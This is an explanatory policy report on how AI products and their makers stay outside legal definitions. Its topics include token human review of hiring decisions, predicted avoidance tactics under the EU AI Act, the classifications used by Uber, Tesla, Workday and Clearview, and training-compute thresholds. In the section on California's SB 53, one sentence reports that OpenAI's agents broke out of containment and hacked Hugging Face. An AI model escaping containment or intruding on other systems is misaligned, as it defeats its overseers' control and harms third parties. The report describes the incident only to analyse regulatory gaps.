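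Those conditions differ from a recruiter's. Someone who reads only the application that the software has already scored has less to add than someone who phones the applicant. Guidance that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An employer that followed this guidance would have to give the recruiter more information than it gives the software, and more than 47 seconds to use it.

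The design of the software also affects how well people review its output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than displaying an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A vendor that competes on ease of use therefore has a reason to leave out features that would make review more effective.

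Software and reviewers can also divide the work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which the software helped decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the reduction did not come from leaving low-risk cases unread. The trial shows that AI can help radiologists, but not that radiologists correct AI. It also involved specialists, one type of image and a clear medical question.

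Even if software predicts fraud better than a human reviewer on average, a driver whose account Uber has closed may want a person to hear their explanation. This is a reason to review decisions when people ask, as the UK's act requires for significant automated decisions. It is a weaker reason to have someone click through thousands of files before anybody has objected.

### Which kind of review the law rewards

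A law that exempts human-reviewed decisions rewards token review as much as careful review, unless the regulator can tell them apart. If the company with 10,000 applications pays a recruiter $40 an hour (an invented rate), spending five minutes on each file costs about $33,000, and spending 47 seconds costs about $5,000. If either review takes the company outside the law, the shorter one saves it about $28,000. Even if the shorter review risked a $500,000 penalty, a company that cared only about cost would choose it as long as the chance of the penalty was below about 6%.

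Accepting that the law applies may be cheaper still. If 5% of the 9,900 rejected applicants asked for a person to reconsider, reading those 495 files for five minutes each would take 41 hours and cost about $1,650. The company would also have to inform applicants about the decisions and consider their objections, which could cost more than the reading. This option has become more attractive in the UK, where the law no longer generally prohibits such decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A company gains less from a pretend reviewer when the duties it would escape are light. The incentive to use one remains much stronger in the EU, where Article 22 still prohibits most such decisions unless an exception applies.

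Some types of evidence that regulators could use are easier for a company to fake than others. A sign-off shows only that somebody clicked a button. Uber's written protocol described a careful review, but the Amsterdam court still wanted to know what had happened to each driver. Logs of how long a file was open are better evidence, but a recruiter can leave a file open while doing something else.

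How often reviewers agree with a system can help show whether their review is genuine. In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Suppose a recruiter reviews 500 files a day, the software is wrong about 5% of them, and the recruiter notices half the mistakes. The recruiter would overturn about twelve decisions a day, so a month without a single change would be hard to explain. A high agreement rate proves little by itself, though, because reviewers should usually agree with accurate software. An employer could also game the test by telling recruiters to overturn a dozen decisions a day, whether or not they were wrong.

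The interview that let Uber defeat the fourth driver's claim is much harder to fake, since the driver can say whether it took place. Uber's drivers could sue because they knew their accounts had been closed and nobody had spoken to them. Most rejected job applicants don't have this kind of information.

What vendors build will depend on what evidence of human review regulators accept. If a sign-off is enough, a button that approves a page of rejections is the cheapest way to satisfy customers. If employers have to show what a recruiter considered for each person, vendors have a reason to build software that asks for the recruiter's own view before revealing the score and records any disagreement. The ICO now expects developers of recruitment tools to review their design and marketing with human involvement in mind. Its 2024 audit noted that many providers had not designed or marketed their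 scores for making decisions, but its 2026 study suggests that customers were using them to make decisions.

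## How else are AI products built or described to fall outside a definition?

A company can also wrap an AI model in ordinary software, label commercial work as research, sell a specialised tool as a general-purpose one, or argue that its customers make the decisions. Researchers have predicted that firms will respond to the EU's AI Act in these ways, but have seen little of this so far. The documented cases come from driving software, hiring and face recognition, and in most of them the company changed how it described a product more than the product itself.

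### Predictions for the EU's AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways firms might practise avoision under the Act, including only those that would save the firm money. It cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have a reason to escape the Act's duties, but a stronger reason not to break it openly.

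The taxonomy has three tiers. A firm can leave the Act's scope altogether, use one of its exemptions, or stay inside the Act but move to a category with lighter duties.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act and courts had not yet interpreted it. They rely heavily on precedents from other fields, including the seed companies and the PT Cruiser, which make their predictions plausible but can't show which methods AI developers will choose. Vendors of high-risk systems have also had little reason to redesign anything, since their duties do not apply yet.

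#### Leaving the scope: a model wrapped in fixed rules

The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Yew and colleagues expect some firms to add a layer of such software to an AI model and present the whole as an ordinary program. They call this "reverse AI washing", after "AI washing", the practice of marketing ordinary software as AI.

In one version, the model prepares data for fixed rules. The hiring tool's vendor could have a language model read each CV and record entries such as "relevant experience: 6 years" and "communication: strong", which the managers' point formula would then turn into a rank. The rank would still depend on what the model recorded, so if the model underrates people who write in a second language, that error would affect their rank.

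This argument looks weak if the vendor sells the model and the formula as one product, because that product still makes inferences from the CV. A vendor would have a better argument if it ran the model only once, in advance. It could use a model to score thousands of universities and past employers, then sell a program that looks up the scores in a table. The employer's program would contain no model, and a regulator would have to ask how the vendor made the table.

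Yew and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the Act that depends on where the systems run. A model outside the EU labels the speech, images and sounds in a video, and a rule-based program, also outside the EU, combines the labels into a single tag that European users can search for. The firm could argue that the Act doesn't cover the model because Europeans use only the program's output. The Act's drafters partly foresaw this, and the preamble extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU.

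#### Using an exemption: research and open source

The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the exemption does not clearly exclude research by companies. It ends when a company puts the result on the market. But a dataset or model can move from a company's research team to its products without anybody checking how the researchers made it. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might knowingly allow this.

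They compare the exemption with one in the international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year for what it called research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice examined how Japan ran its Antarctic programme and ruled that its permits were not for scientific research. A regulator could examine an AI laboratory's work in the same way, though it would be harder to count the uses of a dataset than the number of whales killed.

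The Act also exempts many open-source systems and relieves open-source models of some duties. Yew and colleagues warn that a firm could claim these benefits while withholding documentation or restricting who may use its model. Meta, for example, has promoted its Llama models as open source, but their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence with that kind of user limit doesn't qualify. An open-source licence would not help the hiring tool's vendor, because the exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

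#### Moving to a lighter category: an education tool sold as a general model

The Act's high-risk list includes software that evaluates students' learning or decides who gets a place on a course. The provider of such software must manage its risks, check its training data and design it for human oversight. Providers of most general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A company could therefore release its marking tool as a general-purpose model and mention education as one of many uses, and schools might still use it in the same way.

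The Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A school that used a general assistant to mark exams could take on duties that the developer is far better able to perform. Yew and colleagues think this gives providers a reason to be "unimaginative about downstream use cases". They suggest the relabelling may already be happening, since some companies now offer education products built on general-purpose models. But general assistants were popular before the Act applied, and developers would probably sell them to schools even without this incentive.

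Some of the predicted methods would change how systems are built. A firm that adapts another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", so it might steer the system with written prompts instead of retraining it, even if the results were the same. Developers might also keep a model's training compute under the Act's threshold.

### Cars with a driver who watches

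#### Uber in San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. The permit cost $150, and twenty other companies had one. Holders had to report crashes and cases where the driver had to take over.

California law defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive a vehicle without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because an engineer sat behind the wheel and watched the road. It compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit.

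California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of sixteen Uber cars a week after the launch. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and returned to California in March 2017 with a permit. No court ruled on Uber's reading of the definition. The state's testing rules at the time required a trained driver in every test car, so every permit holder could have made the same argument, which would have left the permit scheme with almost nothing to cover.

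Uber used the definition to defend a design it already had. Three months earlier, it had started a similar service in Pittsburgh, also with engineers at the wheel, in a state that required no such permit. A year later, in Arizona, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the driver was looking at a phone. Excluding cars from a definition because someone is monitoring them relies on that person paying attention.

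#### Tesla's two descriptions

California has since tied its autonomous-vehicle rules to a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, a car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must supervise it constantly. The state's rules apply from Level 3 up, where the system does the driving itself under at least some conditions. Tesla classifies its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software as Level 2.

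Tesla gave its customers a different impression. From May 2021 its website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV decided that this description and the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for thirty days, but the DMV gave the company sixty days to address its use of the word "Autopilot".

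The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It also changed what it sold, which the DMV had not asked for. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, noted that this steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which Tesla was about to sell only by subscription, at $99 a month. Tesla therefore had a commercial reason for the product change as well as a legal one. Gizmodo reported that Tesla later sued to reverse the DMV's decision and still defended both names.

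The DMV's decision that the names misled buyers also supported Tesla's legal classification. The DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, which is why Tesla's Level 2 software needs no permit.

Tesla relied on the same classification when it began a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025. Insurance Journal's *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025) explains that supervised software needs no autonomous-vehicle permit because the state expects the driver to be in control at all times. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* reports that, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, even with a driver, but could carry them in an ordinary vehicle. Tesla has the kind of permit that limousine companies use.

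In early 2026 Tesla told the CPUC that all these rides used a Level 2 system with a safety driver in the driver's seat. Tesla therefore doesn't have to give the CPUC the data that Waymo and Zoox must provide, a senior official there confirmed to Electrek. According to Gizmodo, that data includes vehicle locations, passenger numbers, miles travelled and any time a car is stuck for more than two minutes. Tesla must still report serious crashes to the federal safety regulator, which has required this of makers of Level 2 systems since 2021.

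It also does not protect Tesla from lawsuits. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida found the company 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving a car on Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had looked away from the road.

The definition probably didn't cause Tesla to build a Level 2 system, because the software needed supervision when the company first sold it. But the definition does seem to have shaped Tesla's ride service. When the service launched in Austin in June 2025, Texas required no permit, and Tesla put its safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In California, a person sits in the driver's seat. Tesla therefore runs different versions of the service in the two states, much as websites show privacy notices only to some visitors.

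Uber has since taken the opposite position, asking the CPUC to distinguish clearly between driver assistance and autonomous vehicles and to regulate how Level 2 ride services describe their cars. Tesla opposed the proposal, saying that its customers consent to its terms and learn before each ride that the car uses a Level 2 system. Uber now sells rides in other companies' driverless cars, so a stricter distinction would burden Tesla, its competitor.

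### A vendor that says its customers decide

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

American employment discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was none of these because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected much of that argument and allowed the case to proceed. She reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs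 that function. She wrote that distinguishing between the two would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

At the hearing, the court had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. The EU's Court of Justice worried about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

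Lin also said that if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and removed everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivered the rejections would be the employer's agent. Workday's software was different because, according to Mobley, it recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way". Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds candidates for employers.

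#### What the court has decided since

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin considered the central question the same for all of them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to Workday's recommendations. By contrast, whether New York City's law applies depends on that weight.

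Workday then argued that the group should exclude people assessed by HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024, because HiredScore's tools were a separate product built on separate technology. Lin rejected this in July 2025. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review Online essay, that the court defined the group by whether the software does things like "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. Moving a feature to a different brand or code base therefore doesn't take it outside the definition. To exclude a customer, Workday must show that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used the AI features to score or screen anyone.

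Workday also argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets only employees, not applicants, sue over a practice that harms older people without intent to discriminate. It said an earlier ruling in applicants' favour had lost its basis when the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies in *Loper Bright*. HR Dive reported that Judge Lin disagreed because the earlier court had not relied on deference.

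In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood stress in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, an analysis from the law firm Duane Morris, that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers are liable.

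These are all preliminary rulings, in which the court largely has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated, or that it rejected Mobley.

On 10 November 2026, Workday repeated its original argument, describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It asked the court to refuse a nationwide class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. It said each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and most of the 15,000 have no evidence that the software ever scored them. It added that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly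 500 that had not.

That comparison is crude, though it would matter if it held up. Most applications for any job end in rejection or silence, so a tool could make older people's chances considerably worse without the effect showing up in the comparison. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

#### Defence or design?

Like Tesla, Workday gave customers one description and the authorities another. On its website, as quoted in Mobley's complaint, Workday offered to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". "Dispositioning" means deciding what happens to an application. In court, Workday says employers make those decisions.

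There is no sign that Workday designed its software around the word "agent", which has been in federal discrimination law since 1964. Companies that sell software to many businesses usually let each one choose its own settings. Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions therefore looks like a defence it found after designing the software, although a company facing discrimination lawsuits may now add settings partly to support that defence.

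The rulings also give other vendors a reason to change their products. The fixed formula that takes the hiring tool outside the AI Act could help its vendor here too. The tool would then apply the employer's criteria by rote, so the vendor could argue that it was no longer the employer's agent.

Tools that only make recommendations are harder to classify. Chang argues that their vendors should count as agents if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, even if the employer keeps the formal right to decide. On this view, a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves is not an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

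A vendor outside one definition may fall within another. Eightfold's software recommends candidates to recruiters. In January 2026, applicants sued the company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on companies that compile reports about people. Chang suggests that the applicants' lawyers avoided the agency argument because Eightfold doesn't reject applicants automatically.

### An algorithm separated from its database

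Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a face search engine for the police. Its algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To identify someone, it does the same with a new photograph and searches its database for the closest match.

Regulators objected that Clearview's system violated people's privacy. According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview responded that its algorithm was neutral because it was a separate technical component from the database. The outcomes varied widely.

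| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| United States | Most states have no law that stops Clearview. To settle an Illinois lawsuit in 2022, it agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide, or to Illinois police for five years. |
| European Union | Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it. |
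| Canada | Clearview withdrew in 2020. Privacy commissioners found in 2021 that it had broken the law. |
| Australia | In 2021 the privacy regulator ordered it to stop collecting images of people there and to delete those it had. |

Sun and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to privacy law and use the case to illustrate how unclear the line between a model and a system can be. The argument about separate components probably had little effect on the results. Clearview didn't need it in most of the United States, and the regulators objected to collecting people's faces without consent, which Clearview did whether or not the algorithm counted as a separate component.

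Face recognition systems commonly keep the matching algorithm separate from the stored faces so that the operator can add people without retraining the model. Clearview's design was standard, so the definition did not cause it either, but the company described it in a legally convenient way.

Clearview AI actually separated its algorithm from its database only after the Illinois lawsuit. In 2022 it began selling companies the algorithm alone, so that they could compare faces with photographs they had collected themselves. This protected the people in the scraped photographs more than the company's earlier argument did, since companies that buy only the algorithm can't search the database for them.

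Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers the collecting itself, so a company that still collects the images can't avoid it by calling its matching algorithm a separate product.

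## Do training-compute thresholds change how large models are built?

There is little sign so far that training-compute thresholds change how developers build large models. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less compute than the threshold in California's law on the most capable models. But the company was already training below that threshold before the state passed the law, and better training methods are a simpler explanation for the low figures than an effort to avoid the law. The laws may still miss capable models, because developers can now improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to the compute that counts toward the thresholds.

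### Why lawmakers count operations

Laws on hiring tools apply because of what the software is for. A general-purpose model has no single use, and even its developer can't list everything it can do, so lawmakers worried about the most dangerous models needed another way to identify them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, once or twice a year, so a high threshold doesn't affect the rest of the industry.

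A developer can also calculate the figure before training, by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts being able to calculate the figure in advance as an advantage, because a regulator can intervene early.

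Regulators use training compute to decide which models a rule covers, much as fuel-economy rules use a car's footprint to set its target, but compute isn't what they are ultimately trying to control. Because obligations jump at the threshold, developers can have a reason to stay just below it. Regulators also rely on developers to report their compute, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking those reports.

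### The thresholds side by side

The thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, a thousandfold difference.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | The model can generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports |
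| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A transparency report for each new model; larger firms also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | A safety framework and incident reports, from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Reports to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

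Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's lower figure, 10^23, is only an indication. The European Commission suggested 10^22 in April 2025, then raised it tenfold in guidelines published that July, before the duties began. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and can classify a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

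The laws also differ in what they count toward their thresholds. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict a very large amount of text, then make it more useful through later training. This can include fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts everything intended to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

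Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The EU's method counts all three, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. California's total leaves out the synthetic data and comes to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the state's threshold, unless a regulator persuades a court that generating the data was part of the original run.

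SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, the chips in the 96-day run described above could therefore perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. A developer close to the threshold could lower its count by using 16-bit numbers, but it would get less training from the same hardware.

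### Changing somebody else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model it did not train becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. For ordinary general-purpose models, its duties cover only the change it made.

The same amount of retraining can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on the original model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the compute that developers reported for two open models, 3.3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. A company that spent 2 × 10^24 operations retraining DeepSeek-V3 would use 61% of the original compute and become a provider, but the same retraining of Llama would use about 5% and bring no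 provider duties. A company near the limit therefore has a reason to start from the larger model, even though the result might be more capable.

When the Commission published the guidelines, it acknowledged that few modifications would reach a third of the original model's training compute. Most businesses that adapt a model use a tiny fraction of the original compute, but even a little fine-tuning can change what a model will do.

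### Which laws still reach Anthropic's models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as saying that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

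The EU's 10^25 threshold covers any of these models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Kaplan's figures don't show whether any used fewer, but the Commission could still classify those models as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 works differently because it applies first to developers and then to their models. A company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and "most" implies that Anthropic has trained one. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, Anthropic must also publish a safety framework. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model above the threshold. It could therefore release most of its 2026 models without a report under SB 53, though it publishes detailed reports on its models anyway.

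Even developers covered by SB 53 don't have to report every serious event. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reporting threshold mostly concerns harm, such as death or injury, so a lower compute threshold might have made no difference.

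### What 10^26 operations will buy next year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take a sixth as many in 2027 and a sixth of that in 2028.

| Year | Operations for the same capability | Highest threshold it still reaches |
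|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | California and New York |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | EU systemic risk |
| 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | EU general-purpose model |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | EU general-purpose model |
| 2030 | 7.7 × 10^22 | None |

The capability would drop below the EU's systemic-risk threshold after about fifteen months.

The calculation probably overstates how quickly this happens, because the table assumes that every efficiency gain still applies in full as training runs shrink. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements save less in smaller runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique that makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient makes a run of 10^20 only 10% more efficient.

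Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want to watch the most capable models at any given time, a model as capable as the best of 2026 may not need special rules in 2028. If some abilities are dangerous whenever they appear, a fixed threshold gets steadily weaker. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes the second view and argues that thresholds work only while developers can't train dangerous models below them.

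A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed the same. The investor David Sacks warned that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The same threshold could therefore miss dangerous models trained with little compute and cover ordinary ones trained with a lot.

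### Growing more capable below the line

Developers have several ways to get more from a model without a larger pretraining run.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance on many tasks with a fraction of the compute. The EU's count includes the operations used to generate the teacher's outputs, since these are synthetic data. But neither the AI Act's preamble nor SB 53 mentions the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a covered one if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

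Reinforcement learning counts towards the thresholds, but it can raise a model's abilities without any improvement in pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's own index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

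A developer can also let a finished model use more compute to answer each question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by attempting a problem a hundred times and picking the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the American executive order do not count this compute. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at run time. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, and no experiment supports it as a general rule. Unlike with distillation, the developer or its customers must also pay for additional computing every time someone uses the model.

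SB 53 also doesn't seem to count experiments, another large use of compute. Before a long run, developers test many training recipes on a smaller scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it spends heavily on the large run. These tests make the final run more productive, but under the law's wording they are not part of "the original training run".

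### Is anyone stopping below a threshold on purpose?

Yew and colleagues predicted that developers might keep their training compute below the EU's threshold. To show that the law caused this, researchers would need to find models bunched just below the threshold, similar to the bunching Sallee and Slemrod found in car ratings. The few public figures don't show that pattern. The compute column below uses Epoch AI estimates reported in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*.

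| Model | Training compute | EU systemic risk, 10^25 | California, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24, reported by its developer | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25, estimated | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25, reported by its developer | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25, estimated | Above | Below |

Four models are far too few for a statistical test, and their developers released all of them before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The compute estimates are also too rough to place models reliably above or below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but concluded after Kaplan's disclosure that several of them were probably below 10^26.

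Timing is another clue. In early 2025, months before California passed SB 53, the business professor Ethan Mollick reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). The comparison is imperfect because the federal executive order used the same number and was in force until January 2025, and Anthropic had probably finished most of the training by then. But that order only required developers to send reports to the government.

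A firm that limited training compute only to stay under a threshold would normally stop just short of it, since extra compute would still improve the model. Kaplan's remark that many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 operations therefore also suggests that the threshold wasn't what limited their compute.

Anthropic would also gain little by keeping a model below the threshold. It remains a frontier developer as long as it has one model above the line, so keeping another below would mainly save it a transparency report that it would probably publish anyway. SB 53's heaviest penalty is $1 million per violation. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and aims to produce evidence for later policy. The loss from holding back would be much larger. If training compute kept doubling every six months and efficiency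 kept improving sixfold a year, a developer that kept up with both trends would increase its effective compute 24-fold each year, compared with sixfold for one that froze its training compute at the threshold.

Anthropic's lobbying is further evidence that it was not training below 10^26 to avoid regulation, since a company doing that would have little reason to propose a threshold ten times lower. The draft federal bill with the 10^25 threshold came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the text as a translation of Anthropic's policy ideas into legislative language.

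Cost and efficiency are enough to explain the smaller runs. Larger models cost more to train and serve, and they have not always been better. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Outside estimates put Grok 4 at several times 10^26 operations, so at least one developer was willing to go well past the threshold while state legislators were debating it.

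No developer appears to have said publicly that it kept a training run small because of a law, but a company that had done so would have good reasons to keep quiet. The most likely candidates are medium-sized firms close to the EU's 10^25 threshold, because they don't already have a larger model that brings them under the stricter duties, and the AI Act's fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 18 November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If lawmakers attach those standards to the state's existing compute threshold, developers will have more reason to stay below it.

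### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed judging models by how well they predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower figure means a better model.

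OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on common limits for training, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's expectation that models will gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

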